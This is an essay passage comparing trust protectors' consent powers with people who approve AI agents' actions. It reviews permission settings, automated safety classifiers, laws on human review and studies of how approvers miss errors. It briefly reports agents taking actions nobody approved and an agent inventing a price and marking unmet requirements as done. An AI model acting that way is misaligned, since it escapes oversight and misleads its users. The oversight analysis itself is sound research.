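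The settlor may leave something out of the list. Suppose Tom is about to divorce and Ruth fears his wife will claim half the gift. That is a sensible reason to wait, but it is doubtful whether it counts as waste or harm. The settlor could add "any other serious objection", but this would give Ruth back much of the freedom the list was meant to remove.

### Deadlines, reasons and tie-breaks

A deed can also regulate how the protector and trustee deal with each other, whichever role the protector has. A deadline needs a consequence. If the deed says only that Ruth must answer within 28 days and she does not, the trustee still lacks the written consent it needs. The settlor could treat her silence as consent:

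> The Protector must answer within 28 days of receiving the proposal, the Trustee's reasons and any other information the Protector reasonably needs. If the Protector does not answer in time, this counts as written consent.

If Ruth received everything on 1 March and had not replied by the end of 29 March, the trustee could pay Tom £2 million. Her silence might mean that she had no objection, or that she was in hospital. Counting silence as a refusal, or letting a substitute protector decide, would be safer for a gift of this size. Silence could count as consent for university fees, where delay is the greater danger. Silence would not protect the trustee in either case if the payment was unlawful.

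The start date of the 28 days matters as much as the length of the period. In the Piedmont case the trustees kept their detailed reasons from the protector for about a year. If time had run from their first request, they could have obtained consent by withholding those reasons until the period ended. Twenty-eight days would also be too long for some decisions. Macfarlanes point out that if shareholders are about to vote or a tax year is about to end, a protector who refuses consent settles the outcome, because there is no time for further discussion. For a shareholder vote, the deed might allow two working days and require the trustee to warn the protector as soon as it hears of the meeting.

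Another clause could require explanations:

> A Protector who refuses consent must give the Trustee written reasons at the same time. The Trustee must not show them to any beneficiary unless a court orders it.

This would not get Tom his money, but the trustee could use Ruth's reasons to improve its next proposal or, if they were improper, to challenge her refusal. Keeping the reasons from Tom makes it easier for Ruth to be frank about him. The settlor should also decide whether a refusal without reasons is valid, because otherwise the trustee and Ruth may argue about its validity instead of the gift.

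A tie-break has a larger effect. Appleby's *Privy Council decision in X Trusts* (2026) tells practitioners that a court can break the deadlock when a protector has properly refused consent. This is too confident, since the Privy Council did not decide the point and the Jersey court that claimed such a power did not use it. Collas Crill doubt that telling the two sides to keep talking will help much when each has already considered and rejected the other's position. A settlor might therefore name someone else to decide:

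> If the Trustee and the Protector still disagree 60 days after a refusal, either may refer the proposal to an independent trust lawyer, who may approve it in the Protector's place.

This clause does not tell the lawyer how to decide. Suppose the trustee's gift and Ruth's refusal are both reasonable. If the lawyer asks whether a reasonable trustee could make the gift, Tom gets £2 million and Ruth's veto only delays it. If he asks whether a reasonable protector could refuse, Tom gets nothing, and the referral achieves little that a court could not. If he decides for himself what is best for the family, a stranger overrules either the trustee or the old friend whose judgment the settlor wanted. A settlor who chose Ruth because she knows Tom might do better to name a second friend of the family, and to allow a referral only when waiting would cause serious harm.

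A less drastic clause would let the two sides act on whatever they already agree about:

> The Protector may consent to part of a gift, and the Trustee may then pay that part.

Ruth could consent to £500,000 straight away and leave the other £1.5 million for discussion. The trustee would not have to pay the £500,000, and might withhold it if Tom could not buy a house with it. But the clause would encourage Ruth to name her own figure, and Sir Michael thought a protector should only suggest one.

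## How does the same question arise for people who approve an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending an email, buying something or changing computer code, rather than only answering questions. The main commercial agents wait for a person's approval before taking some of these actions. That person, the approver, holds a power much like a protector's, because he can allow or block the action. The companies that build the agents have written detailed rules about when an agent must ask for approval, but very little about how the approver should decide.

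### When an agent stops to ask

The French company Mistral has one of the simplest rules. Its agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to *Safety and approvals*. In ChatGPT the rule depends on the user's settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels, from asking before the agent reads information in a connected app to never asking. At one middle level, the agent asks only about riskier actions. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see something and making a purchase. Employers can choose a default for their staff. One option in OpenAI's *Admin controls security and compliance for plugins and apps* limits requests to "Important actions", those that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT.

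Agents that write code usually work inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, can by default change files in the user's project without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. It must also ask before taking any action through a connected tool that the tool's maker has marked as destructive.

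When an action needs approval, ChatGPT shows the user a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can decline the action or allow it once. Some users can also choose "Always allow", which lets the agent take similar actions in future without further approval.

Standing permission often has limits. A user of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, can permanently allow it to act on a particular website. But according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent will still ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation there. Similarly, ChatGPT can use a browser on a remote computer, and a user who has allowed it to use a website must still confirm a booking or payment there, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

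Both companies let software answer many of the requests because there are so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the coding agent was asking developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Many developers had avoided the prompts by writing standing rules. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written one for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

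In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a separate AI model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Codex users can make a similar switch. It changes who answers the requests but not which actions need approval, so OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

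### The standard for saying yes

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to review "the app, account, and proposed action" before they approve a request. Suppose a user does this and finds a polite, accurate email to the right customer, but he would rather wait until Monday to send it. OpenAI does not say whether he should approve it. Similarly, the Bermudian consent clause did not specify whether a protector should consent to a rational decision that he would not have made himself.

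The automated reviewers have much more guidance. OpenAI gives its reviewer a public written policy, which companies can adapt. The reviewer checks for destructive actions, leaks of private data, lasting damage to security and attempts to find passwords. It must refuse the most dangerous requests, and it can approve a high-risk request only if the user has sufficiently authorised the action and no rule forbids it. Anthropic's classifier blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for, affect systems it does not recognise or appear to follow hostile instructions hidden in something the agent has read.

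These standards resemble the narrow role, since the reviewer asks whether the agent has authority and whether the action is dangerous, not whether it is a good idea. They are even less demanding in one respect, because a protector with the narrow role must refuse a decision that no reasonable trustee could make, while a foolish but harmless change to a project file would not reach Anthropic's classifier.

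A human approver who only looks for danger may still catch something the software misses, since both companies warn that their automated reviewers make mistakes. He therefore does not need the wide role just to avoid repeating the software's work. Sir Michael Birt's similar argument, that a protector who applied the court's test would be almost redundant, has the same weakness. However, a human approver can also notice that an action is safe but unwanted, which is harder for a reviewer whose rules are mostly about danger.

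### What three laws require of a human reviewer

Some laws treat a decision differently if a person takes part in it, so legislators have had to consider a related question. Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to sort job applications. The agent proposes to reject Leon, and a personnel manager clicks "approve". Laws in the United Kingdom, California and the European Union bear on what her approval must involve.

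In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In that case, the employer must tell Leon about the decision and let him respond to it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Most of the Act's data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026).

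A manager who approves every rejection without reading it has no "meaningful" involvement. It is less clear whether a manager who checks only that each rejection was lawful and reasonable would satisfy the Act. She would have some influence, since she could stop a rejection based on a misread application. But the Act refers to involvement in *taking* the decision, which better describes someone who considers whether to reject Leon than someone who considers only whether the agent was entitled to reject him. Ministers have the power to settle the point by making regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

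California's rules come closer to requiring fresh judgment. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in a significant decision, as the state's privacy agency confirms in its replies to public comments (CPPA, *FSOR Appendix B*). According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, human involvement means that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, consider other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope* describes much the same requirements for a person who hears an appeal against an automated decision. As adopted in 2025, the rules gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions.

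A manager who had to approve every reasonable rejection could not meet this standard, because she would have no authority to change a reasonable decision she disagreed with. In one way California requires more authority than the wide role gives a protector, who can refuse a £2 million gift but cannot reduce it to £500,000. An employee who can only approve or deny a request might not have enough authority either, unless she can decide what happens to Leon after a denial.

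Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many recruitment systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The overseer can therefore exercise fresh judgment, but the article does not generally require him to reconsider every decision. Its closest equivalent to a consent clause covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. They check whether the system has identified the right person, not whether acting on the match is wise.

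The Act is in force, but Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

None of these laws covers most of what agents do. The email to the customer, for example, does not involve a significant decision about anyone. The laws also have a different purpose from a consent clause. They protect Leon, the person the employer is deciding about, whereas an approval request mainly protects the person the agent works for.

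### Where an approver resembles a protector

Briggs and Richards do not mention AI in their judgment, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention protectors in their guides. The parallels between the judgment and the guides are therefore inferences.

Like the Bermudian trustees, an AI agent can do much of its work alone but needs consent for certain important acts. The Privy Council took the short list of such acts in the trust deed as a sign that the settlor wanted a second opinion on the merits. For agents, the approver's role can depend on the request, even when the approval button is the same. If an agent wants to buy a sofa, the user probably cares whether it is the sofa he wants. But Codex asks for approval to use the network mainly because a connection could expose private data or bring in hostile instructions, so a check for danger may be enough.

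**Waiver.** The Board read the protectors' power to waive consent as a sign that they were not there just to check legality. The agents' settings fit this reasoning well, because Anthropic lets users waive their own preferences but keeps some safety limits fixed. A user of Claude in Chrome can waive his approval of most actions on a website, but he can't waive it for purchases, account creation or permanent file deletion.

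The reasoning applies less well to Codex, because its user can turn off the sandbox and the approval requests together. A company may let a user turn off even a safety check simply because the computer belongs to him. So the power to waive approval shows that the choice is the user's, but it is weak evidence of what he should consider when he receives a request.

The companies also limit how far a waiver extends. If a Claude Code user tells the agent that it can "force-push" (overwrite the shared copy of a project), the classifier will still block it unless the user names the branch (the version of the project that the agent may overwrite). Even then, the permission normally covers only that one action. A protector who waives the consent requirement would be wise to be equally specific.

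A protector often knows the family better than the trustees do, and a user knows his own wishes better still. The user may know that a customer's father has just died and that a cheerful sales email would be cruel. That knowledge is of little use if he can only check whether the email is accurate and within the agent's instructions. This is the best reason to give approvers the wide role, but it applies only where the approver knows more. Someone with no training in programming may know less than the agent about a technical command, and has little to add to a safety check.

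An approver needs to know the reasons for a proposal as much as a protector does. He cannot tell from a card that reads "send £900 to Harlow Supplies" whether the agent noticed that Harlow had sent the same bill twice. Mistral lets users see the agent's reasoning as well as its intended action, while OpenAI promises ChatGPT users only a description of the app and the action.

Users can also give the agent reasons. Before Claude Code starts a large task, for example, a user can ask for a plan, reject it and explain what the agent should change. Sir Michael encouraged this kind of discussion between trustees and protectors.

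### Where the comparison fails

**The agent has no duties of its own.** A protector reviews the work of a trustee whom the beneficiaries can sue for carelessness. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so anyone it harms has to sue the people or companies behind it instead. The approver may be the only person who considers the action before it happens, which is a reason for him to do more than a protector would.

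Gloster's main argument for the narrow role, that a free veto takes the decision away from the trustee, also does not apply here, because the agent has no right to decide that a user could take away by overruling it. The user can even tell the agent exactly which proposal he will accept, which Sir Michael forbade protectors to do.

**Agents make many requests quickly.** A protector might spend a month on one gift. If an agent made 200 requests in a day and its user spent three minutes on each, he would need ten hours. The objection that the wide role is too burdensome was speculative in Bermuda, but it is plainly right about an agent that asks this often. Applying the narrow role to every request would not solve the problem, since carefully checking 200 technical commands would also take all day. It is more practical to let software check the routine actions and send the user only those on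 which his opinion matters. Even then he may not read them carefully, as Anthropic's figures on approval suggest.

**An agent has no court to appeal to.** A trustee can ask a judge to set aside a protector's irrational refusal, but an agent whose user is being unreasonable can only explain its proposal. In Claude Code and Codex, the agent often turns to the user after the software has refused an action. The user's decision is not always final, because some of Anthropic's blocks remain whatever the user says in the conversation, and OpenAI's reviewer can refuse an action again after the user has approved it.

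This matters less than it would in a trust, where a refusal can lead to deadlock. A user who disagrees with his agent can give it new instructions or do the job himself.

**The biggest difference is that a user usually decides on his own behalf.** Briggs and Richards explain that fiduciary duties bind people who voluntarily take them on. A man whose agent is booking his holiday has undertaken nothing to anyone, so he can refuse a sensible flight because he dislikes the airline's colours. He is less like a protector than like the divorced wife in *Re Forster's Settlement*, whose consent protected her own income, or a landlord whose lease does not require him to be reasonable. For him, the choice between fresh judgment and a check for rationality is only a practical question of how to spend his time.

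Someone who approves an AI agent's actions is much more like a protector when she acts for someone else, as an employee does for her company or a solicitor for a client. She may not use her power to favour a friend. She can reasonably ask whether her job is to look for errors or to decide what is best, and in many workplaces her employer will not have told her.

### A disputed invoice

OpenAI's examples of tasks for ChatGPT's cloud browser include reconciling invoices and updating accounting records. In an invented case, Marta keeps the accounts for a small furniture maker, and an agent prepares the company's payments for her approval. A builder who refitted the workshop has sent a bill for £18,400, the agreed £15,000 plus £3,400 for extra work. The workshop manager has complained that the new extractor fan barely works.

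The agent proposes to pay the bill in full. It explains that the manager ordered the extra work by email, that the builder has promised to repair the fan, and that paying within a week earns a 2% discount, worth £368. The company has told the agent that it may propose payments of up to £20,000.

If Marta's job is only to check the proposal, she asks whether it is within that limit, whether the bank details are the builder's, whether the agent has considered the complaint, and whether a sensible accounts manager could pay. The answer to each question is yes. Many businesses would take the discount and trust the builder's promise, so she must approve the payment.

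If Marta's job is to judge the proposal for herself, she can refuse. She remembers that the same builder once took five months to return after the company had paid him in full, and she thinks the company should keep back £3,000 until the fan works, even if it loses the discount. If her job were only to check that the proposal was rational, she could tell the agent about those five months, but she would have to agree if it considered them and still reasonably proposed to pay in full. That result makes some sense in a trust, because the settlor chose the trustee to make the decision. It is hard to see why a company would want its accounts manager to defer to software in this way, unless it had delegated the decision to the agent to save her time.

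Marta should refuse under either role if the agent has missed a relevant fact, as Ruth should when the trustee has overlooked the tax charge on Tom's gift. For example, the workshop manager might have complained about the fan only by telephone, leaving the agent with no record of it. If the agent were then told about the fan and proposed the same payment again, the outcome would depend on Marta's role.

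Now suppose the fan works, but Marta thinks she could have talked the builder down by £200. Ruth should often accept a good gift that she considers second-best, since the trustee decides how much to give. Marta has no such reason to hold back, so she can tell the agent to ask for £18,200. But she may sensibly decide that £200 is not worth another week of emails.

She still cannot treat the company's money as her own. If the builder is her former husband and she refuses to pay him out of anger, she misuses her position in either role. If she owned the business outright and ran it in her own name, she could refuse for that reason, although the builder could sue her for what she owed him.

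The choice of agent affects how much Marta has to do. With ChatGPT's cloud browser, she would have to confirm the payment even if she had permanently allowed the bank's website. Claude in Chrome could not make the payment at all, so she would have to make it herself. She would get no guidance from either agent on whether to approve a bill that is reasonable but that she would rather not pay yet, and none of the three laws is likely to apply to an ordinary builder's bill. Her employer could settle the question with one sentence in her instructions, such as one telling her to refuse any payment she thinks is bad for the company, even if the contract allows it.

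## Can human approvers exercise independent judgment in practice?

Marta's employer can tell her to refuse any payment she thinks is bad for the company, but the instruction achieves little if she clicks "approve" without thinking. Recent studies suggest that people who supervise AI agents often approve routine requests this way. They disagree far more when an agent asks about something they have their own views on, such as the plan for a whole task. Most of the evidence concerns the narrow role, because researchers can plant an error and count who misses it, but they have no set of correct answers for whether a payment is wise.

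### How often people refuse

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users have opinions about the choices in a plan, but few care how the agent lists the files in a folder. Some of the rejections may be requests for small changes, so users did not necessarily think that 39% of the plans were bad. But someone who rejects a workable plan because he prefers another is exercising independent judgment, and the plan rejections are the best sign in Anthropic's data that approvers do so.

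People can also use their judgment without refusing anything. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. The figure does not show how many changes people approved, refused or even read. An engineer may guide an agent carefully and then only glance at the result, or may closely review a change that needed no steering.

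Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they supervise agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". About three quarters took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and two thirds were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. These concerns are mainly about danger and authority, so even the careful readers seem to have applied something close to the narrow standard.

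People supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic* summarises an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The default settings required approval for each action, so part of the rise came from people choosing the settings they preferred. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That works for an edit they can undo, but it would not help Marta once the bank had sent £18,400 to the builder.

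### What approvers miss

In one experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A simple check for danger would have been enough to catch the command, so most of them were in effect applying no standard.

Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. But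 even if the true refusal rate were several times higher, most people would still miss the command.

More time helps people catch faults, but only if they check the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden fault. In one, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they failed.

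In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault, the participants did some checking beyond the required test. But in 23 tasks the checking was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again. In another five, a participant produced evidence of the fault but did not see what it meant. Marta could make the first mistake by adding up the builder's figures twice, which would not reveal that the extractor fan barely works.

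The participants were checking code against written requirements, a narrow task with a right answer. Checking properly took nearly twice as long, but the extra time may not have caused the better results, since stronger programmers also caught more faults. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence.

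Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that approvers can also miss an agent's guesses. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

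In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A judge asks a similar question about a trustee's decision before blessing it, but these participants asked it too superficially. A proper narrow check would include whether the agent had the facts it needed, because a sensible method can still rely on an invented price. These approvers were therefore applying a weaker check than the narrow role requires.

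The aquarium task also contained a question that only the user could answer. Prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. None of these choices is an error, so an approver who checked only for mistakes would have had to accept whichever one the agent made.

### Does it help to judge first?

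An approver normally sees the agent's proposal before forming a view, which encourages automation bias, or accepting a machine's answer too readily. Doctors are the best-studied example. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The experiment therefore shows how far people can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work.

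In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI system's estimate in view. The AI improved their results overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one.

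The obvious remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before answering, and the rest wrote their own answers, consulted the AI and then revised. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), which could also be chance.

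Judging first brought no gain in this trial, probably because the AI was so accurate. It scored 87% alone, so a doctor who followed it would usually have done well. The doctors also had no extra knowledge to contribute, since they and the AI read the same written case. Marta, by contrast, remembers that this builder once took five months to come back, and the agent doesn't. The trial can't show what is lost when an approver with such knowledge forgets to use it after reading the agent's proposal.

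The researchers in the trial had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the answer seems to have influenced it anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. If Marta wants two independent opinions, she should write down what she would pay before she opens the agent's proposal, and not show the agent her note until it has made that proposal.

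### Explanations and easier checking

Approvers need reasons, but a clearer account of an agent's work can make them more confident without making them more accurate. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared several summaries of what the agent had done. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took almost two minutes longer on each with the checklist. The summaries came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

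The researchers then built the checklist into a fuller display and tested it against the original one. With the new display, participants who recognised a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds instead of 271. But the reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Their confidence in those answers averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed to the problem, because a tick appeared whenever the agent's own record showed that it had met the requirement, even if it hadn't.

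*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

The effort of disagreeing matters too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Refusing an approval request usually takes extra work too, because approving takes one click, while someone who refuses must often explain what he wants or do the job himself. Marta might refuse bad payments more often if holding back part of a bill were as easy as approving it.

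Greater involvement can also do harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) examined people who helped an agent plan and carry out everyday tasks. They could repair flawed plans and stop risky actions, but their involvement did not consistently improve the results. Too much involvement could be undesirable when the agent's plan was already good. An approver with the wide role can reject good proposals as well as bad ones, and experiments with planted errors rarely measure the harm from rejecting good ones.

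### Do people judge better when they judge less often?

If approvers are tired of requests, sending them fewer should improve their decisions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

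One group had to approve or reject every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. The second group spent longer on each decision, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but was no stricter. It approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group.

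A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant later asked for approval, they approved 67% of the actions they had not requested. Before the simulated day began, participants had said that the assistant should never take certain actions, but they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that it asked about.

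Yan counts every approval of an unrequested action as a failure of protection. That is fair if the approver's job is to keep the assistant within its instructions, but these participants were playing the user, who may decide she wants a lounge pass she didn't request. In the first group, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. They evidently thought about what each action would do, even in eight seconds. The reversals are better evidence of weak judgment, though people sometimes change their minds when they see a particular case.

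Careful approval also cannot help if an agent never asks for it. An agent may not ask because it misjudges the scope of the consent it already has. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for actions that nobody had approved.

### Leaving the routine check to software

The best reply to these findings is that people should stop checking every action for danger. A model can do that without getting tired, and people can keep the decisions that depend on what they want.

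The evidence for the first half of this reply is strong. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. On this task, human review raised the share of commands caught by about half a percentage point and required interrupting someone for every request.

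Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Even after improvements, the automated check missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

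There is much less evidence that people then make better decisions about the rest. The closest test is Yan's second group, whose members were no stricter when they had fewer requests. But they faced ten requests in about two minutes, far fewer than the hundreds a day that tire programmers. Anthropic says that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, but that measures output, not the quality of judgment.

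Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives an example of how approval might be divided between software and a person. A programmer named Kai lets the software check the agent's actions in all his own coding. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns this off and reads each review himself. That seems sensible, because a filter for dangerous commands won't catch a comment that is tactless or raises a point the colleague has already dealt with. But this example covers only one satisfied user and appears on the seller's website.

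Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a longer-term objection in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that people who only supervise software gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it, and they recommend rotating reviewers, adding deliberate pauses and having people keep practising the work itself. Their position paper draws heavily on older research into automation. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give the argument some support, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference, so skill at the work itself seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool.

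Dividing the work also requires someone to decide which requests a person sees. Suppose Marta's agent prepares 200 payments a month, and software clears 190 and sends her ten. She could spend 15 minutes on each and still finish in half a day. But a filter that checks only for danger would clear the builder's bill. Her employer would have to set the software to send her the payments where her opinion might matter, such as those above £5,000 or to any supplier the staff have complained about.
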